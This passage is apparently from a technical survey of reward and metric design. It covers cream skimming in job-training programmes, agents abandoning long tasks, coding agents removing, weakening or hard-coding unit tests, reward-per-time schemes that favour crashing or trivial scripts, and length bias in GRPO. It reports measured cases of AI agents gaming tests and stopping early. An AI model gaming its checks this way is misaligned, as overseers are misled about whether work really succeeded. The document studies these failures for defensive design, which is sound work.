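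But agencies may have caused only part of this gap of about nine percentage points, because people also decide whether to apply. A later study found that people with fewer than ten years of schooling often didn't know about the programme. Comparing participants with all eligible people therefore probably exaggerates how selective the agencies were.

Researchers had better data for Corpus Christi, Texas, where they could compare accepted applicants with the other applicants. Staff there favoured people with lower expected earnings, the opposite of cream skimming. The researchers attributed this to a social-work culture that put the neediest applicants first. Financial rewards for a high placement rate don't necessarily outweigh the other motives of the staff who choose clients.

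Agencies could also improve the rate by choosing when to count a client. Some helped people search for work without formally enrolling them, then enrolled only those who found jobs, recorded them as successful placements and closed their cases. This kept people who didn't find jobs out of the denominator. In 1992 the Department of Labor ended this practice by requiring agencies to count anyone who had received an assessment or a substantial service.

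JTPA offered states a statistical model that lowered the target for agencies with harder-to-serve clients or weaker local economies. Its successor programme dropped this automatic adjustment in 2000. A Department of Labor review in 2002 found that some states were registering participants at only half the earlier rate. It also found signs that local agencies were registering people according to their chance of success, though start-up problems may also have contributed to the drop.

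Cream skimming could be efficient if the easiest clients benefited most from training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, tested this with data from an experiment that randomly assigned applicants at 16 JTPA agencies to training, which let them estimate the effect of the training. The official short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-term benefits of training. But the overall gain or loss from cream skimming was small.

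Only one of seven such studies in Barnow and Smith's review found that good scores on the usual measures consistently went with larger benefits. That study covered a programme that gave similar training to similar people. The example above therefore shows how a placement rate can mislead, but it doesn't represent a typical difference between easy and hard clients. Even when choosing easy clients does little harm overall, it can conflict with the law's aim of helping the people most in need.

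### Trained agents that decline or stop early

Surgeons and training agencies can understand how a published rate will affect them and change their behaviour. An agent could learn to decline tasks without understanding the rate, because training could reinforce declining whenever it raised the reward. But none of the studies discussed here trains an agent using its success rate on tasks it may decline or hand over, so they don't directly show that an agent would learn to avoid hard tasks to protect its rate.

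Agents sometimes stop long before finishing a task. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 1,050 business tasks in simulated settings such as logistics and finance. Each task consisted of many smaller goals, which the agent had to complete with a limited number of tool calls. Liu and colleagues sorted the tasks into five sizes by how much interaction a working solution required.

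The average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. Liu and colleagues then looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its allowed tool calls.

The study doesn't identify the cause of this behavior, which looks like giving up on hard work. The agents may have lost track of what remained, wrongly believed that they had finished, or learned in training to end long tasks early. They couldn't protect their success rate by quitting, because the benchmark kept every assigned task in the denominator and counted unfinished ones as failures.

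Further attempts also helped less on large tasks. For runs that had encountered a failure, Liu and colleagues compared progress at the number of calls the working solution used with progress after an allowance of extra calls. The extra calls raised the share of goals completed from 61.0% to 88.6% on the smallest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the largest. They still raised full task success on the largest tasks from 5.3% to 27.4%, so an agent that stopped early could miss tasks it would otherwise have completed.

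A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and let both decline tasks. One copy would be rewarded for successes divided by attempted tasks, and the other for successes divided by assigned tasks. If the first copy declined more tasks and completed fewer, developers could attribute the difference to the denominator. They would also need to check what happened to the declined tasks, since handing a task to a more capable agent could be the right choice even if it raised the success rate of the agent that declined it.

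## Test pass rates when the agent writes or alters the tests

An agent that has to attempt every task can still raise its score if it controls the tests used to score its work. Programmers check code with unit tests, which run code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected output. Coding agents often have permission to edit these tests, because writing tests is part of the job. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the agent can change both the number of tests passed and the total number of tests.

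Suppose a program passes 7 of 10 tests. The agent leaves the program alone and changes only the tests:

| Reward | No change | Three failing tests removed | Twenty trivial tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's tests passed | 7/10 = 70% | 7/7 = 100% | 27/30 = 90% |
| 1 for passing all the agent's tests, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the original ten tests passed | 70% | 70% | 70% |

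The agent could also weaken the three failing tests, for example by changing each expected answer to whatever the program returns. The score would then be 10/10, and a check that only counts tests would not detect the change. An all-or-nothing reward makes padding useless but increases the incentive to remove the failures, because doing so raises the reward from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.7 to 1.

Padding a test suite with trivial tests helps the agent only if its program is scored on different tests from the programs it is compared with. Suppose every program in a GRPO group is scored on the same ten tests, and one passes *p* of them. Adding twenty tests that every program passes changes its score from *p*/10 to (*p* + 20)/30. This shrinks the gaps between programs to a third of their size, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels the change.

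### How often agents change tests

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents at Huawei to repair real software. Before they added defences, the agents edited test files in 2.4–19.4% of cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, reviewed training runs automatically and found tampering with tests in 3.69% of them and with the software that runs the tests in 8.25%. The first group succeeded 47% of the time and the second 41%, against an average of 60%. These figures don't show that tampering lowers success, because the team had already closed some loopholes and agents may also tamper more when they are stuck.

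*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by altering tests to contradict the written task. It tells agents to follow the task and leave the tests alone, so they can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real repositories when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. On repository tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer.

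These rates describe 2025 models on tasks that they could not pass honestly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined four coding agents in ordinary work and found much less cause for concern. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

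Agents can also write weaker tests without trying to cheat. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test changes in real repositories added mocks, compared with 26% of other test changes. A mock stands in for a real component, such as a database. Mocks are normal practice, but a test that relies on them can pass even if the real components don't work together.

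### Fractional rewards on fixed tests

Developers reward the share of tests passed because an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal when every attempt fails. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on programming problems whose tests the model couldn't change. The table shows its GRPO results on new problems.

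| Model | Reward | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All-or-nothing | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| | Share passed | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 46.4% | 59.1% |
| | Share passed | 44.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All-or-nothing | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| | Share passed | 22.8% | 28.8% |

The fractional reward distinguished between more programs but didn't lead to better final results. Li and colleagues explain that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A program may pass many tests using a crude method that can't be developed into a correct solution, and a nearly correct program may fail most of them because of one small mistake.

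The problem is worse in software repair, where most tests check existing features and pass before the agent does anything. Suppose a bug comes with 2 failing tests and 98 passing ones. An agent that changes nothing scores 98%, while one that fixes the bug but breaks three other tests scores 97%. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the plain share of tests passed, and its performance soon collapsed. The average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, which favoured leaving the code alone.

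Their own method groups tests that the same patches pass, so a hundred duplicates count as one test. It gives more weight to a group when fewer kinds of patch pass it, and no weight to tests that every patch passes. If a later patch fails one of those tests while others pass it, the test regains its weight. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the resulting agent solved 38.3% on the first attempt, compared with 34.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. A fractional reward can therefore help if it doesn't count every test equally.

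### Code-A1

Good tests are scarce, so some developers have the model write its own. If one model earns rewards for both its programs and its tests, it can write easy tests that its programs are sure to pass. The usual safeguard is to hide the program while the model writes the tests, but tests written this way tend to miss mistakes specific to that program.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models with opposed rewards. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass more tests, and the test model gets a higher reward when those programs fail. The test model can safely see the programs because writing easy tests lowers its reward.

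A test with the wrong expected answer would also make programs fail, so half of the test model's reward is the share of its tests that are valid. A test is valid if it runs, doesn't repeat another test and matches the answer of a known correct solution. The test model could maximise this share by writing a single safe test, so Wang and colleagues require exactly five tests each time.

Fixing the number of tests doesn't make them useful. The test model drifted towards trivial tests when it was rewarded only for validity, and training became unstable when the reward was based only on difficulty.

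Wang and colleagues also score new programs on a saved list of tests that earlier programs failed, which discourages the code model from reintroducing old mistakes. They compared the full method with training on fixed tests and with self-play, in which a single model wrote both programs and tests. The scores are averages over three programming benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
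|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but beat fixed tests by no more than about one point. When Wang and colleagues hid the programs from the test model, the smallest model's score fell to 55.00, below self-play. Separating the two roles therefore seems to help mainly because it lets the test model target a particular program's mistakes. The self-play model also couldn't see the programs when it wrote tests, so the comparison with self-play doesn't measure how much harm easy, self-serving tests would do.

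In one example, a program had to find every set of three numbers in a list that added up to a target, without repeats. It passed the human-written tests even though it failed to remove duplicates. After training, the test model generated a test that exposed this error, using the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0.

### CoSPlay

Code-A1 needs a correct solution to every training problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, do without one. Their system works while a model is answering a question and doesn't train it. The model writes a pool of programs and a pool of tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It then repeats four steps:

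1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, excluding tests that none pass, because such a test may share a mistake with those few programs.
3. It picks the test that the most programs pass, short of all of them, and asks the model to repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that all programs or no programs pass.

A test that every program passes, or that none passes, can't help to choose between programs because it affects every score equally. Replacing such tests keeps the number of tests constant, so the system can't improve pass rates just by shrinking the denominator. Finally, the system selects the program that passes the most tests and breaks ties by checking which programs agree on new inputs.

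With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of problems with a correct selected program from 22.1% to 33.2%, and the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. But a test that every program fails may be correct and expose a mistake they all share. Hu and colleagues recognise this risk and replace the programs before the test, though they still discard the test if no program passes it later.

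### Pass-rate bands in self-generated tasks

Some systems also have the model write the tasks it trains on. Rewarding the task writer more when more attempts succeed could lead it to write trivial tasks, while rewarding it more when they fail could lead it to write impossible ones. Systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero therefore reward the task writer for tasks that the model solves some of the time. These tasks also produce the mixed results that GRPO learns from.

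A common rule is to try each task eight times and keep it if between one and seven attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of keeping the task is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is 99% when *p* is 0.5, but only 8% when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. The rule therefore removes most tasks that the model nearly always gets wrong, including tasks that could correct a mistake it makes consistently.

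*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this by training a small model to misread two phrases. The model took "at most *n*" to mean "fewer than *n*", and it counted "the *k*-th smallest" from zero, so it gave the second smallest number when asked for the first. It then wrote tasks, tried each one eight times and trained on its correct solutions to the tasks within the band.

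When the answer key came from running the model's own programs, it contained the programs' mistakes, and accuracy on the "at most" questions never rose above 3%. Chauhan and colleagues then used a key from a copy of the model without the misreadings, and after three rounds accuracy on these questions reached 23–58% across four runs.

The model gave the second misreading more consistently, in at least 99% of its answers. In the first round of one run, the new key was right on 395 of the 428 relevant tasks that the researchers could check, but the filter kept only one such task. After six rounds, the model still gave the misreading in 96% of its answers. In another run the figure fell to 61%, so the filter doesn't always block a correction. Chauhan and colleagues couldn't identify the reasons for the drop.

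Widening the band to include tasks with no successes wouldn't solve this by itself, because the model would have no correct solution to learn from. Chauhan and colleagues suggest hints, more attempts or a demonstration from another model, but did not test these.

### Three defences

The most direct way to stop an agent from removing or weakening tests is to keep the scoring tests out of its reach. Du and colleagues withhold them until grading and undo any edits to test files. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a stricter version that copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment and adds the hidden tests there. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored performance on those tasks, though agents could still write code that recognised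 particular tests.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's score on the hidden ones was 43–48 percentage points lower. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may come from agents trying and failing to make the features work together.

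All-or-nothing scoring on a fixed set of tests stops an agent from making up for a failed hard test by passing easy ones, but it weakens the training signal. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 47.9% of groups produced a signal under this reward, compared with 75.1% under CodeLift. A single faulty test can also leave every correct program without a reward.

Neither of these defences improves weak tests, but rewarding tests for exposing faults can. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) provides some evidence that better tests matter, having trained agents on the same tasks with either the original tests or strengthened ones. The agent with the stronger tests mastered fewer training tasks but did better on other tasks, which suggests that some of the other agent's apparent successes were false. But a reward for exposing faults needs a reliable way to check the tests, such as Code-A1's correct solutions. Without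 one, a test that wrongly rejects a correct program gets the same reward as one that finds a real fault.

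## Rewards divided by time or by length

If the reward depends only on the result, an agent earns the same amount for a task whether it takes a minute or an hour. A designer who cares about speed can divide the reward by the time taken. The agent controls that denominator, so the averaging rule applies to time as it does to capital, claims and tests. But sometimes reward per unit of time is what the designer should want.

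### When saved time can be reused

Suppose an agent does one job after another and chooses how to do each in the same way. A job brings an average reward of E[*r*] and takes an average time of E[*δ*]. Over a long period *T*, the agent finishes about *T*/E[*δ*] jobs and collects about

*T* × E[*r*]/E[*δ*].

Since *T* is fixed, the agent collects the most reward by maximising E[*r*]/E[*δ*]. This follows from the renewal-reward theorem. The argument works because a minute saved on one job goes into other jobs, which earn reward at the average rate. The deduction for time implied by the ratio therefore equals the reward that time would earn elsewhere.

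The theorem requires a ratio of totals. Suppose two methods each earn 10 points per job. The first takes 1 minute on half its jobs and 9 minutes on the rest, while the second always takes 4 minutes. In an hour the first earns about 120 points and the second 150. But if the designer rewards each job with its own points per minute, the first averages about 5.6 and the second 2.5, so training favours the first method even though it earns fewer points per hour.

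In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov applied the same reasoning to animals that feed in patches. The longer an animal stays in a patch, the less food is left, but moving to the next patch takes time. If *g*(*t*) is the food gained after *t* minutes and travel takes *τ* minutes, the animal's rate is *g*(*t*)/(*τ* + *t*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*)/(*τ* + *t*).

This is Charnov's marginal value theorem. The animal should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to its average rate, including travel time. Suppose a bird finds 12√*t* berries in *t* minutes at a bush, and the next bush is 4 minutes away.

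| Minutes at the bush | Berries | Berries per minute, with travel | Current gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 16 | 48 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The bird does best by leaving after 4 minutes, with many berries still on the bush. If the next bush were 16 minutes away, it should stay for 16 minutes.

### Semi-Markov decision processes

In the Markov decision processes described earlier, every step counts equally. A *semi-Markov decision process* gives each action a duration as well as a reward. If *ρ* is the policy's long-run reward per unit of time, the value of an action is

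*r* − *ρδ* + the value of the next state,

averaged over the possible outcomes. The agent pays for time at the rate it earns overall, which can differ from the rate available in its current situation.

A test problem in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, by Tian and Yang, illustrates the difference. An agent meets four situations equally often and can skip any of them. Skipping takes 0.35 units of time and earns nothing. The table uses the problem's intended average rewards and times, and leaves out options that are never best.

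| Situation | Option with the highest rate of its own | Option that is best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 in 1 unit | 0.50 in 1 unit |
| Rich | 0.75 in 1 unit | 0.75 in 1 unit |
| Fast or slow | 1.00 in 1 unit | 1.80 in 2 units |
| Poor | 0.16 in 1 unit | Skip |
| All four | 2.41 in 4 units, or 0.60 per unit | 3.05 in 4.35 units, or 0.70 per unit |

In the third situation, the slow option earns less per unit of time than the fast one, 0.90 against 1.00. But its second unit of time brings in 0.80, more than the average of 0.70 per unit, so taking it is right. Skipping the poor situation is also right, because the agent spends the time saved on something better. An agent that declines poor work isn't necessarily gaming its rate.

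### One-off jobs and results that don't add up

The argument fails when the bird can't use the time it saves to earn the average rate. If it is at the last bush of the day and has nothing else to do, it should keep picking. If it could instead do something worth 1 berry per minute, it should stay for 36 minutes and collect 72 berries. The bird would leave after 4 minutes with 24 berries if it followed the rate rule.

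Indivisible jobs cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent has an hour and can do either a 5-minute job worth 10 points or a 60-minute job worth 50. The short job earns more points per minute, but if it can't be repeated, the agent gives up 40 points by choosing it.

Dividing reward by time also makes sense only if rewards add up across jobs. In a competition that counts only the best entry, an agent gains nothing by resubmitting the same entry. If one program scores 0.80 in 5 seconds and another scores 0.95 in 5 minutes, the first has about fifty times the reward rate, but the second wins. The same applies to a bridge design or a medical diagnosis, where a better result can be worth far more than the minutes saved. A time penalty may still be sensible in these cases, but it should reflect what the time is worth elsewhere, and a ratio can make it much too large.

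### Reward-rate Policy Gradient

Tian and Yang trained agents to do machine-learning engineering by writing scripts that load data, train a predictive model and save its predictions for grading. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats writing each script as one action, whether the script runs for seconds or for many minutes.

Their method, Reward-rate Policy Gradient (RPG), charges each script for its running time. On MLE-Bench, a set of tasks taken from data-science competitions, one round goes as follows:

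1. The agent writes 128 scripts. Each one runs for at most 600 seconds, or 1,200 on four tasks with large datasets, and returns a score *r* and a time *δ*.
2. A statistical model of recent rewards and times simulates 1,000 batches of results. RPG divides total reward by total time in each batch, and takes the 95th percentile of these rates as its estimate, *ρ̂*.
3. Each valid script gets the relative reward *r* − *ρ̂δ*.
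4. A standard training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes scripts with higher relative rewards more likely.
5. RPG ranks up to 1,280 stored scripts by relative reward, and the agent tries to improve the top 128 in the next round.

Dinkelbach's algorithm finds the best policy for one charge before changing the charge. RPG changes both the policy and the charge during training, which avoids running many slow scripts for every update. In simulated problems like the one with four situations, it did about as well as, or better than, an older method that compares every possible policy.

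Tian and Yang also prove limits on how far the estimated rate can drift in simple problems without long-term consequences. If each estimate is within a factor of 1 + *γ* of the rate it targets, *ρ̂* ends up no higher than (1 + *γ*)*ρ*\*, where *ρ*\* is the best achievable rate. The lower limit is much weaker because it depends on the ratio of the longest running time to the shortest. With running times from 0.1 to 600 seconds, the lower limit falls below zero, and so rules out almost nothing, once *γ* exceeds about 0.02%.

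### What the 19.2% and 85.7% measure

On MLE-Bench, Tian and Yang compared RPG with an agent trained on scores alone. Both agents used the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and had instructions to keep their scripts efficient. Tian and Yang followed many chains of successive improvements, added up the running time in each chain, and recorded the average score across chains at fixed points in time. At the last point, RPG's score was better by a relative 19.2%, averaged over 20 of the 22 tasks. This average excludes the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

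The 19.2% therefore measures how good the scripts were within a limited running time, not how much faster they ran or how much the best script improved. It averages percentages from different kinds of score. On a task that involved identifying who wrote horror stories, an example script from the ordinary agent took 13 seconds and had an error score of 0.727. One from RPG took 5 seconds and had an error score of 0.469, which is 35% lower.

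The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a prediction error, or loss, of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Here the 85.7% is the relative difference in how far below 3.28 each method got in the same time. If the ordinary agent had ended 0.010 below the target, at 3.270, an 85.7% larger margin would mean a loss of about 3.261, which is less than 0.3% lower.

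The NanoGPT result comes from two runs of ten training steps each. A stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, turned the agent's proposals into code. The two agents' rewards also weighted lower loss against speed differently, so the time penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Scripts that fail at once

A script that crashes on its first line earns no reward but takes almost no time, so its relative reward is close to zero. By Dinkelbach's theorem, the best policy also has an average relative reward of zero when the estimated rate is exactly right. Crashing therefore ties with the best policy and beats every honest attempt with a negative relative reward. If the estimate is too high, the best policy's average falls below zero, and crashing scores higher.

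Suppose the script with the best rate scores 0.90 in 10 seconds, which is 0.09 per second, and a slower one scores 0.95 in 20 seconds.

| Estimated rate per second | 0.90 in 10 seconds | 0.95 in 20 seconds | Crash in 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.65 | −0.008 |
| 0.09 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.009 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −1.05 | −0.010 |

Crashing every time would give a true rate of zero, the worst possible. The perverse optimum comes from the charge, which replaces the ratio during training. RPG is vulnerable to it because the 95th percentile is a deliberately high estimate. The older method in the simulations subtracts a safety margin from its estimate, so the result is usually too low, and a good script still scores higher than a crash.

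A crash resembles the skip option in the problem with four situations. Skipping was worthwhile there because the agent moved on to a different situation. On MLE-Bench, the next script is for the same task, so crashing saves time but gives the agent no new opportunity.

Tian and Yang anticipated the problem. They treat every invalid script as if it had run for the full 600-second time limit and subtract another 10 points, so its reward is −10 − 600*ρ̂*. At an estimated rate of 0.09, that is −64. If the 10 points were the only penalty, a valid script that ran for 200 seconds would lose 18 points for its time and rank below a script that crashed instantly. With both penalties, every valid script ranks above every invalid one.

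### What the failure penalty leaves open

The penalty doesn't apply to a worthless script that produces a valid file. For 15 of the 22 tasks, the reward is the competition's own score, such as AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A script that gives every case the same prediction has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and could finish in about a second. At an estimated rate of 0.09 per second, its relative reward would be 0.41, compared with zero for the honest script, which scores 0.90 in 10 seconds. Repeating the trivial script would push the estimated rate towards 0.5 per second, at which the honest script's relative reward would be −4.1.

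This happens because a rate depends on which score counts as zero. Subtracting 0.5 from every AUC score wouldn't change the ranking by score, but it would reduce the trivial script's reward to zero. The other seven tasks are less vulnerable because their reward is the script's percentile on a leaderboard, where a trivial entry should rank near the bottom. Tian and Yang don't report agents submitting trivial predictions, and RPG's higher average scores suggest that its agents mostly didn't submit them.

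The penalty also makes ambitious scripts very risky. At −64 per failure, raising the chance of failure by one percentage point lowers the expected reward by about 0.64, which is more than most possible improvements on a score between 0 and 1. The penalty grows with the estimated rate, so the agent loses more reward per failure as it gets better. And since the penalty is the same whether a script crashes after one second or ten minutes, the agent has no incentive to check for errors early.

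On NanoGPT the corresponding shortcut is to stop training early. The basic reward is 10 minus the final loss, and loss falls fastest at the start. Suppose one run reaches the target loss of 3.28 in 600 seconds, while a shorter run stops at a loss of 4 after 200 seconds. With a penalty of 0.01 per second, the full run gets 0.72 and the short one gets 4. A 5-point bonus for reaching the target raises the full run's reward to 5.72, but in this example the bonus is large enough only if the penalty is below about 0.014 per second. Because the bonus is fixed and the penalty changes, developers would need to check that the bonus remains large enough.

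### Dividing the loss by the length of an answer

GRPO usually divides by answer length, though its designers didn't intend this division as part of the goal. It normalises each answer's reward within the group to get the answer's *advantage*, then averages the training signal over the answer's tokens. An advantage of −1 therefore becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and −0.001 per token in a 1,000-token one.

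Ignoring the limits GRPO places on large updates, an answer *o* with advantage *A* and length |*o*| changes the model in the direction

(*A*/|*o*|) × ∇log *π*(*o*),

where *π*(*o*) is the probability of the whole answer. This is the same update as if the designer had divided the advantage itself by length. The table shows the effect in a group where half the answers are right, along with what happens when a constant replaces the length.

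| Answer | Weight per token, divided by length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Training reinforces short right answers more strongly than long ones. It also suppresses short wrong answers more strongly, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. A model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer, much as a writer can lower an error rate by adding sentences.

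Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) while studying why reasoning models write longer answers as training proceeds. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign of better reasoning. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They found the same length division in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length, so the division does no harm.

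In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was similar.

### How much the length of answers changes

Hard questions produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so wrong answers can be longer than right ones even without this bias. *R²PO* (2026) reports that over 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 school mathematics questions grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. The gap was already 69 tokens before training, and GRPO added only 14.

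*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than a model trained only on right answers. This fits the explanation that the incentive to write more comes from the penalties for wrong answers.

The effect of dividing by length depends on how much the lengths of answers to the same question vary. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports this variation for two models at the start of training. The standard deviation of answer length within a question was 1.10 times the average for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and 0.45 times the average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning. Dividing by length made training unstable for the first model, whose wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, but training remained stable for the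 second.

### The small effect on accuracy

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and compared four alternatives to GRPO's standard formula. One divided by a constant instead of by length, and another was Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across the four. Two runs of the same version with different random seeds differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a standard run, so its advantage was about the size of the random variation.

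The comparison covered only 80 training steps, and answers in the standard run averaged fewer than 140 tokens, so the bias had little chance to affect training. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect when answers run to thousands of tokens.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers, with limits of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. It compared GRPO's averaging within each answer to a popular alternative that averages over all the tokens in a group. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, at its peak and at the end of training.

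| Model and training data | Highest, per answer | Highest, per token | Final, per answer | Final, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% | 36.0% | 34.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% | 35.4% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% | 48.8% | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% | 48.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |

Averaging over tokens gave the higher peak accuracy in three of the four cases, but the lower final accuracy in three. It is also biased. If wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, each counts twice as much, and the penalties outweigh the rewards. Huang and colleagues therefore average over tokens separately for answers that scored above the group's average and those that scored below it, then weight the two results by the number of answers in each set. This gave the best final accuracy in three of the four cases.

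Dr. GRPO avoids a divisor that changes with length, but its updates are noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). The bias from such a divisor doesn't explain every difference between training on right and wrong answers. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat its experiments on training with only right or only wrong answers, performance followed the same pattern.

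### When the balance between right and wrong answers breaks

In a single GRPO update, the pressures towards short right answers and long wrong ones can largely offset each other. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, therefore consider the length bias minor in GRPO. They found a stronger effect in GSPO, a later method that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

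With common settings, GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones when it limits updates. Right answers then dominate the updates and push the model towards shorter answers, and wrong answers do little to counteract this. When the researchers trained a model that reads both images and text, its answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made answers grow longer under GSPO as well.

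A correction called LUSPO multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, it raised accuracy over GSPO by up to 2.9% for one text model and 6.9% for another. The length division can therefore matter a good deal when another part of the method removes one of two effects that would otherwise balance.

### Rewards that really are divided by length

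Some designers divide the reward by length to make answers shorter. *ERR+* (2026) rewards a model for becoming more certain as it reasons. Without a divisor, the model could get more reward by adding up small gains in certainty over a long answer. Dividing by length produced shorter answers but greatly reduced accuracy, because hard problems need more steps and not every step brings the same gain. Dividing by the logarithm of length worked better, since the logarithm grows much more slowly.

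Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can have the same problem. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that dividing by length lowered scores on two of its benchmarks. The division made the model maximise the average reward per token instead of the total reward for the answer.

Selecting short answers for training can also make a model's answers longer. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method that samples 16 answers to each question and trains on only the 8 shortest. They expected shorter answers, but the answers became longer than with ordinary training. They suggest that the filter removed the long wrong answers before training could penalise them. A variant of the method ranks answers by reward per token. If wrong answers earn zero, this variant would rank them all last regardless of length, so many of them could be left out of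 training and go unpenalised.

Shorter answers can still be more accurate. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a per-token penalty that was larger on questions the model usually got right. On AIME 2024, the best version reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without the penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The best length varied with the model and the benchmark, and they had to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

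## Replacements for a rate, compared on one example

Instead of a rate, a designer can use a fixed denominator, a penalty for each error, a minimum accuracy or coverage, or a combined score such as F1. These can be compared directly on the 100-question example, in which the model has a 99% chance of being right on 20 questions, 80% on 50 and 20% on 30.

The table shows the best policy under each objective. The last column gives the wrong-answer penalty that would give Chow's rule the same threshold, if a right answer earns 1 point.

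| Objective | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted | Implied penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 99% | 99 |
| Right answers out of all 100 | 100 | 65.8 | 34.2 | 65.8% | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 per wrong answer | 70 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 85.4% | 1 |
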